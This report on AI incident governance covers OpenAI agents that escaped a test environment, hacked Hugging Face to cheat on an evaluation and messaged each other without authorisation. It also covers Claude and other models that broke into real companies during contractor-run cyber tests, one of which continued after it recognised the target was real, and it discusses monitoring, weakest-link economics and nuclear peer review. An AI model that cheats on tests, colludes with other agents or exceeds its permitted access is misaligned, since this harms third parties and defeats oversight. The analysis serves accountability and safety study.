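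OpenAI looked well beyond the software weaknesses for causes. The agents were trying to cheat on a test by finding its answers elsewhere, and they rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents continued because they wrongly believed the scoring software would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It found this with monitoring software that it had improved using what it knew after the incident. The software is therefore useful for reconstructing this incident, but the finding doesn't show how well it would catch an unfamiliar one.

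OpenAI also commissioned an outside analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the intrusion but not the signs in May or the first security response on 5 July, which matter most for explaining why nobody stopped the agents earlier.

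To correct the problem, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access and put more computing power into monitoring the models' written reasoning. It also turned the failure into a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during the same evaluation. According to the technical report, this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer of agents' actions on records from the incident and says the reviewer would have flagged many dangerous actions. The report's account of this check gives no figure for how many it would have missed.

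### Grok's images and the Australian health portal

A fault in a consumer product can be visible to the public from the start. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into reports of widespread nonconsensual sexually explicit material on the social network X, which people had made with xAI's publicly deployed model Grok, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department gives no date on which xAI recognised the problem, contained it or told anyone affected. By comparison, OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within two or three days of the update that caused it and had reversed the update about two days later.

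The time measures are also harder to apply to images of real people. If xAI blocks new images, it has stopped the unsafe behaviour, but people may still be sharing copies of old ones. For someone in such a picture, containment is complete only when the copies are gone. Notifying that person is also difficult, because she may never have used Grok and the company may not know who she is.

Detrow and Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, report California's allegation that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. IBTimes UK describes the data involved as non-public. California includes the case in its complaint about OpenAI's development, training and testing of models, so it was apparently another laboratory incident. Neither account specifies whether the agent was in training or under test, who first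 noticed the access, or when OpenAI contained it or told the Australian government. Even without these details, the June date matters because prompt detection would have given OpenAI a warning before it resumed its cyber evaluations in July.

Delays like this appear to be common. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for such disclosures and promised to lean towards openness even when unsure how much an event mattered.

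### California's suit and the number 80

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, in part by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests models. It also claims that the company's unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

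Much of the press coverage repeated the number 80. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the complaint alleges more specifically that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that the company reported these cases and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The cases might include an agent that left its test environment and did nothing else, which would be a near miss under many definitions. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that, according to the state, the number exceeds both what OpenAI has disclosed publicly and what outside researchers have found.

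OpenAI does not address the number in the replies these reports quote. Its spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He denied that the company had obstructed the investigation and said OpenAI had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California disagrees about the severity and cites the Australian portal.

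OpenAI has reported that the intrusion happened, that the agents ran with reduced safeguards, and that staff had seen early signs in late May. These facts do not depend on the outcome of the case, but other points remain allegations on which no court has ruled. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the early signs give that claim some support. OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and unexpected cooperation between agents, along with previously unknown software weaknesses. The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

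The state wants the court to prohibit further violations, make the defendants surrender any profits from their violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, although misleading statements to the public could add many more violations. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Detrow and Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. He also thinks the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent that. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident.

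### How public databases collect incidents

The retailer's leaked address would probably never reach the news, so public incident databases would probably miss it too. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents searches reputable media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from anyone and publishes a ranking of the people who submit the most to encourage more reports.

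The two collections also define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near harm, while the OECD's definition requires that harm has occurred, which excludes near misses.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also raises the question of how to count one fault that harms many people or recurs in many separate applications. The explicit images made with Grok could count as one incident or thousands. If thirty shops use a model that invents refund terms, a database could record one faulty model or thirty faulty assistants. Readers can't rely on totals by category either. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, some based on causes and others on types of harm, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

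Even with perfect definitions, a count of news reports is not a rate of harm. Roughly:

reported incidents = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a famous chatbot has 100 million conversations and causes one harm per million. Journalists cover 10 per cent of these 100 harms, so ten enter a database. A little-known debt-collection assistant has one million conversations and causes 50 harms. Journalists cover 2 per cent of them, so one enters the database. The chatbot has ten times as many recorded incidents, although the debt-collection assistant is 50 times as likely to cause harm in any conversation. The count could also double if newspapers assigned twice as many reporters to AI, even if no system got worse.

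The databases are still useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, and a detailed case can suggest a test that a deployer would not have thought of. They are much less useful for ranking products or judging whether AI is becoming safer, because both require knowing the number of uses and estimating how many harms go unreported.

To make reports from different organisations easier to combine, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes that the body receiving an initial report give it an identification number, which the reporter uses in every follow-up. The retailer could report the leaked address on the first day and add the cause two weeks later, without creating what looks like a second incident. It is still unsettled how much the first report should include. Under the European Commission's template, the reporter gives a likely cause first and the definitive one in the final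 report, while under an OECD proposal the reporter would give detailed categories of failure from the outset. Long forms give analysts more to compare, but a person who has just disconnected a faulty assistant may not know most of the answers.

### Testing legal duties against recorded incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to examine whether the monitoring and reporting that rules call for are visible when something goes wrong. They began with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of deployed systems, and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

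For each incident, Mumtaz and colleagues looked for signs of nine post-deployment measures drawn from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Software searched the incident reports and their metadata for words such as "recall" or "shutdown", then classified each measure as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or having insufficient evidence. They did not compare the software's classifications with legal experts' judgements, but list this as future work.

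They found no evidence of the monitoring described in the AI Act for 77.1 per cent of the incidents. Organisations had recalled, suspended or withdrawn the system in 57.5 per cent of cases, but mostly after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Internal monitoring had first detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5 per cent. Of these, 87.5 per cent counted as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3 per cent of the incidents that outsiders found.

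That large gap is weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it looks. The software judged compliance with the monitoring duty partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident that a company found through its own monitoring was likely to count as monitored. The coding rule therefore produced part of the gap. Mumtaz and colleagues also caution that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably leaves out many incidents that companies found and fixed quietly.

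The 77.1 per cent figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the organisations broke the law. The EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, its monitoring duty covers providers of high-risk systems, and the sample goes back to 2020. Journalists covering a wrongful arrest also have little reason to mention whether the software's supplier was tracking error rates. Mumtaz and colleagues accept that missing documentation may reflect a gap in reporting, but argue that it weakens public accountability either way.

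The paper's most striking number is that 99.6 per cent of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment, which is an advance review of the risks of processing personal data. Another problem is that the paper sets out coding rules for nine measures, and this assessment is not one of them. The remaining 0.4 per cent also matches two of the 480 incidents, which suggests that the percentage covers all of them, although the GDPR applied to only 219.

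Companies' operational records give a very different picture of who finds faults. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. In Mumtaz and colleagues' sample, outsiders found 95 per cent. The two figures measure different things, since the people in the cloud study could include the companies' own staff. Operational records also include faults that monitors caught before any journalist heard of them, while public databases mostly don't. The safest conclusion from Mumtaz and colleagues' sample is that the public rarely sees evidence of monitoring when an AI system fails. They propose a four-phase programme for organisations, with continuous monitoring as the priority, but nobody has tried it yet.

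### Reporting a flaw before it causes harm

Outsiders can also report a weakness that has not hurt anyone. For example, a customer might mistype her order number and find that a retailer's AI assistant reveals part of someone else's delivery address. She should report the flaw to the retailer privately, without trying other numbers to collect more addresses. A useful report includes her exact question, the answer, the time, and how often the problem occurred when she repeated the question.

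Software companies have long handled security flaws in this way, and many pay for useful reports through bug bounties. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that eight clearly had bug bounties and six clearly had channels for reporting problems. These counts cover only what companies say in public, and a company that publishes little may do more than it describes. Reports sent through an official channel may also go unanswered, as most of those from the campaign group CCDH to OpenAI did.

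The channels also differ. Microsoft allows anonymous reports, Anthropic runs some of its bounties privately, and Cohere promises to protect legitimate research. Without such a promise, a researcher who tries to make an assistant misbehave might keep quiet about what she finds, because her testing may break the assistant's terms of use.

The organisation that receives a report often can't repair the flaw itself. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI found weaknesses in JFrog software that it ran on its own servers. It reported them to JFrog, and the two companies reproduced the problems and checked the repairs together. Those repairs could also protect JFrog's other customers. If the problem the student found came from the model, the retailer would likewise have to report it to the model's developer, and include her transcript with the stranger's address removed.

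Flaws in behaviour fit less easily into these channels than flaws in security. A bounty for security holes, for example, may not cover an invented refund term. Other high-risk industries formally collect near misses to help detect danger, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that little work has been done on helping people without technical knowledge report problems. The retailer could remove much of that difficulty with a report button in the chat window that automatically attaches the transcript and version numbers, provided that someone reads the reports.

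## Uneven skills and the weakest link

Suppose the furniture retailer reads every flaw report within a day, while a rival that uses the same delivery company never reads any. If both shops' assistants can look up addresses in the delivery company's records, a flaw that the rival ignores can expose the careful retailer's customers too. The less capable shop then determines the risk for both. In other situations, the rival's neglect harms only its own customers, or one capable organisation can protect everyone.

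### Least, total and greatest effort

Economists treat shared protection as a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they contributed to it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually calculated the amount of a public good by adding up everyone's contributions, and he described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, as in a chain where each person is responsible for one link. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people pursue a prize and the community needs only one of them to win it.

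Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. The strength of a single wall may depend on the total work of its builders or on the height of its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

AI monitoring includes work of all three kinds:

- **Least effort:** protecting shared records that any one badly built assistant can expose. Preventing misuse can also follow this rule, because a person whom one service refuses can try a more permissive one.
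- **Total effort:** collecting incident reports, where each extra report makes a pattern easier to see.
- **Greatest effort:** discovering a fault in a model that many applications share. One skilled tester is enough, provided that she tells the developer and the developer repairs the model.

A single fault can involve more than one rule. If each deployer has to install a filter to fix it, one tester's discovery helps everyone, but the safety of shared records depends on when the slowest deployer installs the filter.

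Varian's model shows how much effort each participant will choose. Let x₁ and x₂ be the efforts of two participants. F combines them by taking the smaller, the sum or the larger, and P(F) is the chance that the system works. Participant i values a working system at vᵢ, pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, and tries to maximise:

P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

In the weakest-link case, a participant gains nothing by working harder than the other, so each matches the other's effort, but only up to the level that its own benefits and costs justify. Many shared effort levels are stable, including very low ones, but Varian treats the highest as the likely one because both participants prefer it. The participant with the lower ratio of benefit to cost sets that level. In the total-effort case, the participant with the higher ratio does all the work and the other relies on it.

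Suppose a large shop and a small one have assistants that share the same address records. A year without a leak is worth 20 to the large shop and 5 to the small one. Each unit of effort costs 1, and effort F gives reliability P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). The small shop stops at 80 per cent reliability, because further effort would cost more than it is worth. The large shop would otherwise continue to 95 per cent, but its effort beyond 80 per cent achieves nothing while the small shop stays there.

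| | Reliability if each shop decides alone | Reliability that is best for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, values of 20 and 5 | 80% | 92% |
| Weakest link, values of 12.5 each | 92% | 92% |
| Total effort, values of 20 and 5 | 95% | 96% |
| Total effort, values of 12.5 each | 92% | 96% |

In the weakest-link rows, the shortfall comes entirely from the difference between the shops. Varian proves that identical participants in a weakest-link system choose the best level of effort without outside pressure. When their costs of effort differ, adding participants makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with high costs.

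Hirshleifer likewise concluded that groups come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary public good, and fall further short with a best-shot good. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), using participants who contributed in turn. As predicted, participants relied on others' contributions least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Most shops may therefore be willing to do their share of protecting common records, but a willing shop may still have no one who knows how to read the logs.

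### Ten organisations, one of them weak

Suppose ten organisations run assistants connected to the same records. Nine of them each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a serious failure that their monitoring misses. The tenth has nobody to check its logs, and its chance is 20 per cent. If the failures are independent, so that one organisation's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one is 1 minus the chance that all ten get through the year:

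| Change | Calculation | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.80 | 26.9% |
| Halve the risk at all nine stronger organisations | 1 − 0.995⁹ × 0.80 | 23.5% |
| Halve the risk at the tenth only | 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.90 | 17.8% |

Improving the tenth organisation reduces the overall risk by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for improving the nine others. Because the nine still matter, this is a "weaker-link" case rather than a pure weakest-link one. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) uses the term for goods where the smallest contribution has the most influence but the others count too.

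The result also depends on the size of the group. With 99 strong organisations and one weak one, the chance of at least one failure is about 70 per cent. Halving the weak one's risk lowers that chance only to 67 per cent, while halving the risk at each of the other 99 lowers it to 51 per cent. A regulator overseeing thousands of deployers therefore can't concentrate only on the weakest.

The independence assumption does not hold if the organisations share a supplier. In an extreme case, a fault in the supplier's software makes all nine stronger organisations fail in the same 1 per cent of years, and the tenth fails in those years as well as in another 19 per cent. The chance of at least one failure in a year falls from 26.9 to 20 per cent, but all ten organisations fail together once in a hundred years on average, which would practically never happen if their failures were independent.

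### When the weakest participant matters less

If each assistant can open only its own shop's records, a leak at the tenth shop does not affect the other shops' customers. Suppose the nine stronger shops have 200,000 customers each, the tenth has 2,000, and a failure exposes all of a shop's customers. On average, failures at the nine expose 18,000 people a year and failures at the tenth expose 400. Halving the risk at the nine large shops would prevent far more harm than halving it at the tenth. But the tenth shop's customers each face 20 times the risk that other customers do, so there is still reason to help that shop.

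A developer can also make up for a weak deployer. If the developer's monitoring catches three-quarters of the serious failures that the tenth organisation would miss, that organisation's risk falls from 20 to 5 per cent and the chance of at least one failure in the group falls to 13.2 per cent. This works only for failures that the developer can see and recognise, such as an assistant handing out a stranger's address.

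### What developers promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI compared the published safety frameworks in which twelve developers say how they will manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

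A developer that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score there was 20 per cent, while the best provisions combined would score 75 per cent.

Several criteria concern what happens after release. Nine of the twelve developers scored 10 per cent or less on monitoring deployed models for new kinds of risk. Six scored 10 per cent or less on checking whether their safeguards still work, while Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, with 43 per cent. Seven scored 10 per cent or less on how often they repeat tests. Anthropic scored 100 per cent on that criterion, and Naver, a South Korean company near the bottom of the overall ranking, scored 90 per cent by promising tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

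Other developers besides Naver have strengths that their overall scores hide. Cohere came last overall but had the clearest process for ranking risks by likelihood and severity. Amazon scored 74 per cent for measures against the theft of its models, compared with 10 per cent for Meta and zero for xAI. The weakest link can therefore be a different company for each kind of risk, and a regulator who looked only at the totals would misdirect its help.

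Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they accept that a developer with good practices will score too low if it writes little about them, while one with detailed promises and poor follow-through will score too high. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also did not judge whether the promised processes were good. SaferAI helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. Anthropic's scores are for a policy that it replaced in February 2026.

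The sample also leaves out the developers that had done the least towards publishing a framework. Six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one but had not done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never made the commitment.

### What developers do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers some of those missing companies and looks beyond written policy. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including benchmark results, outside testing, incident handling and whistleblower protection. Seven experts graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. The bottom three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, come from three different continents, and all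 failed.

Five developers appear in both rankings:

| Developer | Overall score, Stelling and colleagues | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |

The two broadly agree, but they are not fully independent, because the index grades safety frameworks under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues use. Google DeepMind does better in the index than in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. They suggest that such differences can arise because they marked its framework down for vague wording, while broader assessments also credit research and model documentation.

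According to the index, leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sound more reassuring in public than their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation justify. But much of the evidence is what companies chose to publish or write in a questionnaire, which four of the nine did not return. The experts could grade a company's monitoring without seeing it detect a fault, and neither ranking measured how many planted faults each company could detect.

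### When a thorough policy makes monitoring worse

A deployer's policy can be just as poor a guide to its skill. For *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet interviewed 17 leaders in 2025 at a global financial firm they call FinCo. When its staff began using generative AI tools without permission, FinCo responded with principles, a company-wide policy, review committees and its own secure chat tool.

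Slow procedures undermined this programme, which was strong on paper. The policy took hundreds of people almost a year to write and was out of date when they finished. Regional committees considered low- and medium-risk proposals monthly, and a central committee considered the rest quarterly. A simple prototype that used no sensitive data waited six months for approval. The secure tool already logged conversations and masked personal details, yet staff needed two approvals to open it. Many gave up and went back to unauthorised tools, which spread more widely than before.

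FinCo's rules thus pushed staff away from the one system where the firm could monitor their use. An outside assessor who scored the documents would probably have rated FinCo above a small firm that had only a two-page policy but whose staff all used the logged tool. This account comes from one firm's leaders, and van der Meulen and colleagues do not measure how much harm the unauthorised use did. Still, it shows that the weakest link can be a department, or one impatient employee, inside an organisation that looks strong as a whole.

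### One contractor, four developers

Skilled organisations can also fail through a supplier. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into real computer systems during laboratory tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular. The incidents were unconnected with customers' use of the models. Irregular builds simulated company networks, which developers use before releasing a model to measure how well it can attack computers. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information.

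According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's public notice of 21 July about the intrusion at Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. The company began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

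The six runs made up three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario:

- The imaginary target company had the same name as a real internet domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised at some point in each run that the system was real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
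- A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the target was real, it stopped.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic took about three months to detect it. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI says Irregular told it about a similar problem two days later. In one of OpenAI's tests, too, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, according to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026). On 6 August, Maundrill (2026) reported in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* that a Meta model had exploited a third party's security flaw during an evaluation. Asked the next day whether any other clients were affected, Irregular declined to answer, Martin (2026) reported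 in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

There was at least one more case. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July, but the public learned about Google's case seven weeks after Anthropic disclosed its own. Anyone following the news would have counted four separate failures.

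Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's three different scenarios, but both companies agree that unintended internet access was the main cause. Irregular's engineers had checked that the fictional name did not belong to a real company, but missed a little-known domain. Two other events that summer had different causes. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out and attack Hugging Face, and the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test where it took unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

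### Weakest link or shared point of failure?

The four developers have the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. Their skill did not protect them, because all four depended on test environments from one company. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It resembles the extreme version of the ten-organisation example, in which a supplier's fault makes the strong organisations fail together. Raising the standard of the weakest developer would not have prevented it.

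The involvement of the top four does not suggest that their grades were wrong, either. Only developers that commission demanding tests can have accidents in them, and finding the six intrusions required searching 141,006 records.

Constantin argues that the problem was one of managing a supplier, because a single misconfigured environment was responsible, rather than four developers each losing control of a model. Constantin is right that there was one shared cause, but the models' behaviour still affected how far the damage went, since one Claude model continued after recognising a real target and another stopped. Irregular thinks the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the domain was so poorly secured that most advanced models could have broken in. Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but cautions that three uncontrolled cases can't establish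 this.

The two companies also shared responsibility for the open connection. Anthropic lists checks that either company could have made, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs. Having two companies responsible for these checks adds little if each assumes that the other has done them.

Reading more transcripts would not have helped much. The intrusions occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only a 4 per cent chance of including one. Irregular adds that the intrusions usually came hundreds of steps into a run, and that ordinary screening software is of little use here because it also flags the permitted attacks. A much simpler test would have been to try opening a public website from inside the simulated network before the first run, which would have shown that the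 network was connected to the internet.

Finding the problem followed the best-shot rule. Anthropic searched thoroughly and told the contractor, which told the other developers. But Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had published its own failure, so the discovery depended on OpenAI's disclosure as well as Anthropic's skill.

### Helping or paying the weakest participant

Training helps an organisation that wants to monitor its application but doesn't know how, because it lowers what Varian calls the cost of useful effort. If training halved the small shop's cost in the two-shop example, reliability would rise from 80 to 90 per cent without any rule or penalty. The large shop has a reason to contribute, because moving from 80 to the jointly best 92 per cent would leave it about 1.5 units better off after its own extra effort and the small shop about 0.3 units worse off. The large shop could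 therefore compensate the small shop and still gain.

Training would have helped FinCo less, because its projects were held up waiting for approval. One highly regulated organisation that van der Meulen and colleagues studied sorts its projects into three tiers. Only high-risk projects go to a full committee. Medium-risk projects can use platforms with built-in controls, and low-risk projects can go ahead with approved tools. Staff reassess projects that have grown, because a harmless experiment can turn into a service that thousands of people depend on.

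### Minimum standards and small organisations

A minimum standard deals with an organisation that could do better but has no reason to. Varian shows that a negligence rule can give both shops a reason to check. A court sets a level of care, and only a shop that fell below it has to pay. If the court picks the level that is best for both shops, each will meet it as long as the other does. Making one party pay for all damage does not work well in a weakest-link system, where one idle shop is enough to expose the records. If the small shop always had to compensate the large one fully, the large shop would lose nothing from a leak and could stop checking.

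The right level is hard to determine. A court can compare a wall's height with the height builders normally use, but participants in the NIST workshops said they lacked standards for monitoring AI systems. Stelling and colleagues warn that if many developers measure themselves against each other, the weakest one can lower the standard for all. OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's that Stelling and colleagues assessed both allowed each company to take competitors' weaker safeguards into account.

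High standards can also exclude small organisations. Many projects in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot needed 50 to 100 hours of work for one round of tests. A chain with 300 shops could easily manage that, but a family business with three employees might have to abandon its AI assistant. Large firms would then face less competition, and more customers would depend on the same few systems, creating new shared points of failure. FinCo's experience suggests that the small firm's employees might also paste customers' letters into a free chatbot on their phones without telling the owners.

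The objection is strong against a uniform standard but much weaker against one that depends on what the application can do. An assistant that only describes sofas can cause limited harm, whoever runs it. One that can open a shared address database can harm other firms' customers, even if the shop running it has only three employees. A small shop that can't afford the checks for an assistant with that access can still offer one that only describes sofas.

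### Shared testing, supplier monitoring and limits on deployment

A shared testing service lets many organisations split the cost of expertise. A specialist who has tested forty shops' assistants will know more ways to extract an address than any one shop's engineer. Such a service suits faults that many applications share, but the Irregular cases show its main danger, which is that a mistake by the tester can affect every client at once. Clients therefore need to check the tester. Irregular now plans to agree each test's set-up with its customers in writing and to look for clashes with real names before every run. Anthropic has promised stricter checks on its suppliers, and OpenAI said that it would review its procedures for outside testing, according to CyberScoop.

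Suppliers can also build monitoring into the product, which gives some protection to deployers without specialists. A healthcare organisation described by van der Meulen and colleagues put software in front of its language models to log every exchange, look for invented facts and filter out policy breaches. A cloud host could offer small shops something similar, on by default. This would cost less per shop than training everyone, but another company would then handle customers' conversations, and a bad update to the filter would reach all the shops on the same day.

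The remaining remedy is to limit who may deploy what. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework lists access for vetted users as one of three safeguards against misuse, along with resistance to manipulation and monitoring of use. A developer can't enforce such limits on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Limits are most useful when they apply to particular tools or data, because a shop can then keep a harmless assistant while it learns. The three-person business could start with product questions only, on a host that keeps logs by default. Before connecting the assistant to shared addresses or refunds, the business would have to find most of the faults that a tester had planted in a copy of the assistant.

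## Companies reviewing each other

The furniture retailer could ask engineers from a rival shop to plant those faults and see which ones its staff notice. The rival's engineers would understand the work, but they would also learn where the retailer is weak. For more than forty years, American nuclear operators have sent staff to inspect each other's plants despite similar worries.

### A visit to a nuclear plant

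In 1979, after reactor fuel melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to build or run a US commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, checks that plants obey the law, while INPO compares them with standards that are often higher than the law requires.

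INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes an evaluation that each plant hosted about every two years at the time. The team had 15 to 20 experienced people, plus reactor operators and other specialists from different companies, some of the host's own staff and a senior industry executive. They examined operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, as well as how seriously managers took safety. They also watched the plant's operators handle simulator exercises, so they saw how people responded to a fault and not only what the manual told them to do.

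USA Communications' *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes how the Prairie Island plant tried out a revised version of this process. The full team spent the first week at the plant, then returned to Atlanta to study the material and begin its report. In the third week, a smaller team went back to the plant to check the findings.

The plant's owner receives a written report of strengths and weaknesses. At a closing meeting, INPO privately gives the owner's chief executive a score from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The team may also share impressions it cannot yet support with data. The public sees neither the report nor the score, but the industry's mutual insurer can read the reports. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes a chapter by INPO, the results affect what members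 pay for insurance. In 1991, however, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the regulator, the NRC, did not routinely use INPO's evaluation reports.

The owner must commit to specific corrections, and the next team checks whether they worked. If the owner does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the owner's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last resort INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done so by 2007, but INPO expected that a suspended company would struggle to get insurance and therefore to keep its plant running. If a company breaks federal rules and fails to report it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out.

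The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) organises similar reviews in other countries. Its team leaders must have reached the level of plant manager and have at least ten years in the industry, according to NEI Magazine. Rosatom's *WANO Peer Review Started at Kursk NPP* describes a two-week review of a Russian plant by 27 experts from ten countries. WANO visits each plant every four years and follows up two years after each visit. Because a plant can decline considerably between visits, WANO now also collects about 60 indicators every quarter, such as whether maintenance backlogs are growing, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. WANO does not evaluate the plant's design, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

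### Why the operators agreed

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives the best-known explanation of why nuclear companies review each other. After Three Mile Island, nuclear executives believed that another serious accident, at any company's plant, could turn the public and the government against all of them, so even a well-run company had a selfish reason to care about the worst-run one. The companies also had less to fear from sharing information than most rivals do, because in 1979 American utilities generally sold electricity in protected territories. They kept sharing safety information after parts of the market later opened to competition.

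Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO showed chief executives how each company had scored. An executive who might have ignored an inspector's letter did not want to come last in front of his peers. But INPO repeatedly criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his criticism to the owner's board, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

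### Whether nuclear safety improved

American plants became much more reliable after INPO's founding. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents both fell to about a seventh of their former levels. Output rose from 63 per cent of the plants' maximum in the early 1980s to more than 91 per cent in 2007.

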